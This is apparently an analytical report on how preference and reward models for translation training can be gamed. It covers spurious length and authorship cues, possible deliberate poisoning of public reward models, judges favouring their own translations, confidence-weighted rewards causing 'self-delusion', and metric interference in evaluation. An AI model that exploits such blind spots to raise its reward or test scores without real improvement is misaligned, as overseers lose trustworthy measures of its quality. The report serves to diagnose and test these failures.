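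To test whether a repair has worked, a developer could train a new adversary against the repaired estimator and ask translators to check the adversary's highest-scoring translations. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs cannot show whether the repair worked, since it hardly changed in the counselling study. The search has to be thorough, because Tamber and colleagues found that weak attacks can make a model look much more robust than it is. In their own attacks, they tried 256 variants of a text at each step, for up to 512 steps.

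## How can a reward model be gamed through its own training data?

Training data can create new blind spots in a preference model as well as remove old ones. A model learns whatever best predicts which answer in a pair was chosen, and in mined pairs that could be an answer's length or author instead of its faithfulness. A policy can then raise its reward without becoming more faithful. This can happen by accident, but someone could also corrupt preference data deliberately. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that developers might unknowingly adopt a compromised reward model from a public repository.

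### Cues that the rejected answers share

Omissions make translations shorter. If most mined negatives are omissions, the rule "reject the shorter translation" predicts most labels, and a model can apply it without using the source.

Suppose a reward model scores translations only on length, measured in units of five words, and faithfulness. A, the complete translation of the hospital notice, has 12 words, and B, which omits the emergency department, has 7. Assuming that the omission lowers faithfulness by one unit, A is one unit ahead on both features. One training step on this pair, starting from zero, gives each feature a weight of 0.5. The model then scores C, which invents building work and has 16 words. A is one unit more faithful than C but 0.8 units shorter, so it wins by only 0.1. Length is easier to detect than faithfulness, so a real model might give faithfulness a lower weight.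 If that weight were 0.3 and the length weight stayed at 0.5, C would win by 0.1, and training the model to reject an omission would have led it to prefer a hallucination.

Adding an equal number of pairs that reject C would cut the weight on length to 0.05 and leave the weight on faithfulness at 0.5. A word aligner that counts only linked source words cannot supply those pairs because it does not detect invented content.

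Datasets of questions about images show the same problem. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) reports that the chosen answer is the longer one in 31.5% of pairs in one dataset, POVID, and 67.8% in another, RLHF-V. Ignoring ties, always picking the shorter answer would be right for about 68% of pairs in POVID but only 32% in RLHF-V. Reward models trained on POVID also learned to associate descriptions unrelated to the question with bad answers, instead of checking the image. A translation model could also learn what invented phrases tend to sound like without comparing them with the German.

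Correcting for a cue can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a padded correct one averaging 477. An older model could not tell the two short answers apart, but it usually preferred the padded answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and were less accurate when the correct answer was long. The counselling model that began replying with curt fragments after retraining may have had a similar problem.

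*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models favoured answers with more structure, such as lists, in 89.5% of cases and longer answers in 60.1%. It traces such biases to the training data. Fine-tuning on examples designed to counter them reduced the models' average disagreement with people by only 6.9%.

Style can also reveal which model wrote a translation. In the ACL 2026 version of *M2PO*, GPT-4o-mini and the base model, GemmaX2-28-9B, each write half the candidates. In the human evaluation, experts found errors in 13% of GPT-4o-mini's translations and 27% of the base model's. If the training candidates had the same error rates, about two thirds of the unfaithful ones would come from the base model. A preference model could then learn to score the base model's typical phrasing lower, even in faithful translations.

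*More is Less* (2025) examines this problem in safety training, where the chosen answers came from an existing dataset and language models wrote the rejected ones. Neither matching the average length of the two groups nor keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores made the trained models safe from attacks. The models were probably using a subtler difference in style.

*Icon²* (2025) warns that using different system prompts, temperatures or sampling methods for chosen and rejected answers can produce superficial differences that DPO learns. *M2PO* uses the same temperature for both of its sources, but a developer who sampled rejected answers at a higher temperature to find more errors, and chosen answers at a lower one, would add such a difference to every pair.

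An author cue may be difficult to remove after training. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias without harming accuracy by subtracting the direction in each reward model's internal representation that separates long answers from short ones. They classify sensitivity to the style of particular language models as a more complex bias that is hard to correct with this kind of linear method.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) change the reward model's structure instead. Their model describes each answer with a list of non-negative factors and multiplies these by a shared list of weights. Training pushes most entries in both lists toward zero, so that weak or incidental features drop out. They report that this reduces reward hacking. However, a cue that appears in nearly every mined pair strongly predicts the labels,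 so this method could keep it.

An easier precaution is to train a small classifier on the pairs with the source sentences removed. Its accuracy should be somewhat above 50%, because chosen translations often read better. But if it correctly predicts most labels in the mined pairs, where fluency should favour the rejected answer, the pairs probably contain a cue unrelated to the source.

### The faithfulness check as a target

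Once a faithfulness check influences the labels, its blind spots affect training. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the check can detect 78, which is about the four-level classifier's detection rate for partial omissions. If training removes 80% of the detectable errors and none of the others, about 16 detectable and 22 undetectable errors remain. Total errors have fallen by 62%, but detectable errors have fallen by 80%, so the check overstates the improvement. It is also less reliable for evaluating this model than before training, because it now misses more than half of the errors, up from 22%.

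In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains on one check carry over to others. They studied a different kind of faithfulness, namely whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. One group of checks measures how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes after an edit to the reasoning, such as cutting it short, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler.

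Sun and colleagues used four checks of how faithful reasoning is. They trained models on the reasoning that one check rated most faithful, either alone or paired with the reasoning it rated least faithful, and then applied the other checks. Training on one check improved results on another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. In the remaining third of cases, the improvement did not carry over, even though the checks are supposed to measure related properties.

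A different kind of check, which makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step, was a better training target. Optimising for it improved the other group of checks in 47 of 55 cases. The choice of check can therefore determine whether training improves faithfulness in general or mainly raises one score.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the training data and Gemini-2.0-Flash to compute the Coverage Score. They say that separating the two tasks reduces the risk of the model "gaming" one evaluator's biases. How much this helps depends on how independent the two language models are.

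An experiment by Pombal and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They generated 20 English translations of each Chinese sentence and had a metric select one, using the others as references. They ran the test with COMET and two language-model judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore. The table compares the judges' selections with the translation model's ordinary output. Higher is better in every column, and chrF measures overlap with a human translation.

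| Translation selected by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric (ordinary output) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge scored its own selections much higher than the ordinary output, and the other judge scored them slightly higher, but their chrF and COMET scores fell. The selections may be better in ways that chrF and COMET miss, or the two judges may share a blind spot. Only human ratings could show which. Agreement between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini could also have either explanation.

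*M2PO* is less exposed to this problem than reinforcement learning. The classifier grades a fixed set of translations once, so the model cannot keep producing new translations until one is wrongly graded highly. The four labels also limit the possible gain, because no translation can score above a full match. The GRPO and GSPO experiments lack the protection of a fixed set.

### A judge that grades its own translations

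GPT-4o-mini wrote half the candidates for the ACL version and graded all of them. If it misses a word when translating, it may miss the same word when grading and so grade its own translation too leniently. This could explain why it left "completely" out of the recycling notice and then labelled its own translation a full match.

Such leniency can change rankings, because labelling a high partial match as a full match raises a translation's score by 43%.

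Pombal and colleagues cite studies, one of them on translation, in which language-model judges tended to favour answers from their own model family. Fein and colleagues cite a weaker effect in reward models, which on average ranked answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher. These findings make self-preference plausible in *M2PO*, but they do not show how large any such effect is there.

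The three published examples also don't settle whether GPT-4o-mini is biased towards its own translations. It labelled its own translation a full match in all three, but the human experts gave that label to 87% of its translations, so an unbiased judge would do the same about 66% of the time.

The version without commercial models is a useful control because the base model writes every candidate and a different model grades them. The grader might still favour a related model, but if it raised every candidate's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The classifier raised the Coverage Score by 0.54 points in this version and by 0.88 in the version that uses GPT-4o-mini, so self-preference cannot explain all of the classifier's benefit.

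Self-preference could account for some of the remaining 0.34 points. GPT-4o-mini's translations are more faithful than the base model's, with an average Coverage Score of 97.71 on WMT23 compared with 96.09. A judge that favoured them only for their style would still push the trained model towards a better translator, and Coverage would rise. But the two versions also use different graders and candidates, so the difference may have nothing to do with self-preference.

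The bias would be easy to measure directly. Wang and colleagues could use GPT-4o-mini to grade the 900 expert-assessed translations, which were produced by GPT-4o-mini and GemmaX2-28-9B. If it gives a full match to its own translations more often than to GemmaX2-28-9B's when the experts found an error, it is favouring itself. Grading them would cost about five cents at the rate the team reports for the training data.

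### When a model's confidence enters its own score

*M2PO* also gives increasing weight in the ranking to the confidence of the model being trained. If confidence alone decided the ranking, the model would learn to prefer the candidates it already found likely, making them even more likely, and no outside information could correct a mistake. In the October 2025 preprint, Wang and colleagues warn that a reward based only on the model's own probabilities is prone to reward hacking.

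They tested this in the ACL version by varying $\alpha$, the weight on confidence.

| Weight on confidence ($\alpha$) | Coverage Score | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| 0 throughout (external scores only) | 96.98 | 89.44 |
| 0.5 throughout | 97.01 | 89.08 |
| 1 throughout (confidence only) | 96.67 | 88.32 |
| Rising from 0.3 to 0.7 | 97.35 | 89.48 |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 97.62 | 89.55 |
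| Rising from 0.1 to 0.9 | 97.87 | 89.67 |

The model trained using confidence alone had the lowest scores of any trained model, but it still improved on its starting point. One reason may be that half the candidates came from GPT-4o-mini. Another is that a model's confidence contains some information about quality.

Wang and colleagues attribute the lower Coverage Score of the schedule from 0 to 1 to unchecked hallucinations, which they call "self-delusion". Their "clipped" schedule stops at 0.9, so the external scores always have some influence.

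That influence is small by the end. At $\alpha = 0.9$, A ranks above B only if A's lead in the external scores is more than nine times B's lead in the model's confidence, with both measured in standard deviations. At $\alpha = 1$, B ranks higher however large A's external lead is.

The evidence for self-delusion is weak. The schedule from 0 to 1 exceeds 0.9 only in the last tenth of training, and its Coverage Score is 0.25 points below that of the clipped schedule. This gap is less than twice the rough standard error of 0.14 for the difference between two models, and that standard error excludes variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the model's own hallucinations become more probable during training, which would be a more direct test.

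The timing of the external scores appears to matter more. All three rising schedules give confidence an average weight of 0.5, but their Coverage was 0.34 to 0.86 points higher than with a constant weight of 0.5. Learning from external scores first may make the model's confidence a more accurate measure of candidate quality by the time it gets more weight.

The case for using confidence at all is also incomplete. It rests on the finding that GemmaX2-28-9B's confidence rose with faithfulness on *HalOmi*, but another model wrote those translations. GemmaX2-28-9B's own errors are a harder test, because it produced them by assigning them high probability. Confidence was also measured before preference training, but it is weighted most heavily near the end of that training.

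### Why evaluation can miss all of this

Testing a reward model on held-out pairs will not reveal that it has learned a cue if the same cue also separates preferred from rejected answers in the test set. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for such cues in the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2. In one part, nine of the ten features that best identified the rejected answers concerned length, formatting or other properties unrelated to particular words. A reward model that had learned these cues could score well on that part without judging the content. Held-out mined negatives have the same weakness if they were mined in the same way as the training pairs.

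Testing the finished translation model avoids this problem but creates another, because the test metrics may be related to the one that labelled the data. In the preprint, Wang and colleagues follow what they call a strict no-leakage principle, never using KIWI-XXL for evaluation and measuring quality with XCOMET and COMET-22 instead. However, Unbabel, a translation technology company, released all three metrics, and some of the same researchers worked on both KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. In the ACL version, Wang and colleagues argue that the gain on COMET-22, from 83.36 to 84.61, shows that the improvement is not specific to one metric. The gain would be stronger evidence if COMET-22 came from a different family of metrics.

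Pombal and colleagues use the term "metric interference" for using the same or related metrics to both build and evaluate a system. In one experiment, they used different metrics to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of ten million, then trained the same small model on each selection. The results for English to Chinese follow. Lower scores on MetricX, a Google metric, indicate better translations.

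| Training data selected by | CometKiwi | XCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Each metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so using any one of them to choose a winner would be unfair. But every selection beat random choice on all three metrics, which suggests that the improvement was partly real. XCOMET also scored the model trained on MetricX's selection above the one trained on the selection of CometKiwi, its own relative. Their common ancestry is a reason to be suspicious of XCOMET's scores for *M2PO*, but it does not prove that those scores are wrong.

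Interference was stronger when a metric selected the final translations. When COMET selected from 20 candidates for each English sentence, its own score for the Chinese output rose from 87.22 to 88.38 and XCOMET's rose from 84.31 to 85.58, while chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. The drop in chrF alone could mean that the translations were freer. But in the 2024 WMT competition, a system that used COMET this way came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics but not in the human evaluation.

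Preference training lies between these two cases. Pombal and colleagues expect it to cause less interference than using the metric to select the final output, because the metric affects the output only through the model's weights, but they did not test this.

They developed a correction called MintAdjust, which learns to predict the interfering metric's scores from those of other metrics, using systems that the interfering metric did not influence. The prediction then replaces the metric's own score for the system under test. On comparisons with other high-quality systems, this raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.678 to 0.685 out of 1, so statistical correction cannot yet replace human judges. Scoring *M2PO*'s existing translations with MetricX and chrF would still be a worthwhile check, because neither belongs to the same family as KIWI-XXL.

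### The missing experiment

A direct test of mining would train the same model on four datasets of equal size that differ only in their rejected answers.

| Dataset | Rejected answers |
|---|---|
| No mined negatives | The candidate with the lowest quality score |
| Random negatives | A candidate drawn at random |
| Mined negatives | A candidate with a high quality score and a low faithfulness score |
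| Verified mined negatives | A mined negative that translators have confirmed as unfaithful |

Comparing mined with random negatives would show whether the search itself helps, and comparing verified with unverified negatives would show how much damage false negatives do. The first dataset is the baseline because it follows the usual labelling rule.

The first three datasets can use the same source sentences and chosen answers. The fourth would need some different sentences, because translators would discard many of the mined negatives and the developer would have to replace them. If only 31% were valid negatives, as in the earlier calculation, collecting 1,000 verified negatives would mean checking about 3,200. That would take around 34 hours at the pace of Agrawal and colleagues' linguists.

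The design also has to rule out the problems described above. Rejected answers in all four datasets should have the same mix of authors and similar lengths. The model that checks faithfulness should not have written any of the candidates, and the model being trained should have no influence on the ranking. Professional translators who do not know which model produced which translation should then judge the results for faithfulness and fluency.

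**How many sentences the judges need.** By the Coverage Score, partial errors made up 6.1% of translations after CPO and 3.0% after *M2PO*. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(0.061 \times 0.939 + 0.030 \times 0.970\big)}{(0.061-0.030)^2} \approx 705$$

translated sentences. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. Four models would need about 2,800 judgements, or roughly 30 hours of work for one language pair. The formula assumes that each model translates different sentences. If all four translate the same ones, the test can usually detect the difference with fewer.

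Several comparisons at once need a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% among three comparisons raises the requirement to about 940 sentences per model.

A more serious problem is that mining alone may have a smaller effect than the whole of *M2PO*. If it produced only half the reduction, from 6.1% to 4.55%, the test would need about 3,300 sentences per model to detect it reliably. A test with 700 sentences could easily miss it, so a negative result would not show that mining is useless.

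Judging more sentences also cannot correct for random variation between training runs, so each dataset should have at least three runs, with the judged sentences divided among them. Wang and colleagues report that training *M2PO* takes about two hours on one H100 graphics processor. Twelve runs of similar length would take about 24 hours, and human judgement would be the main cost.
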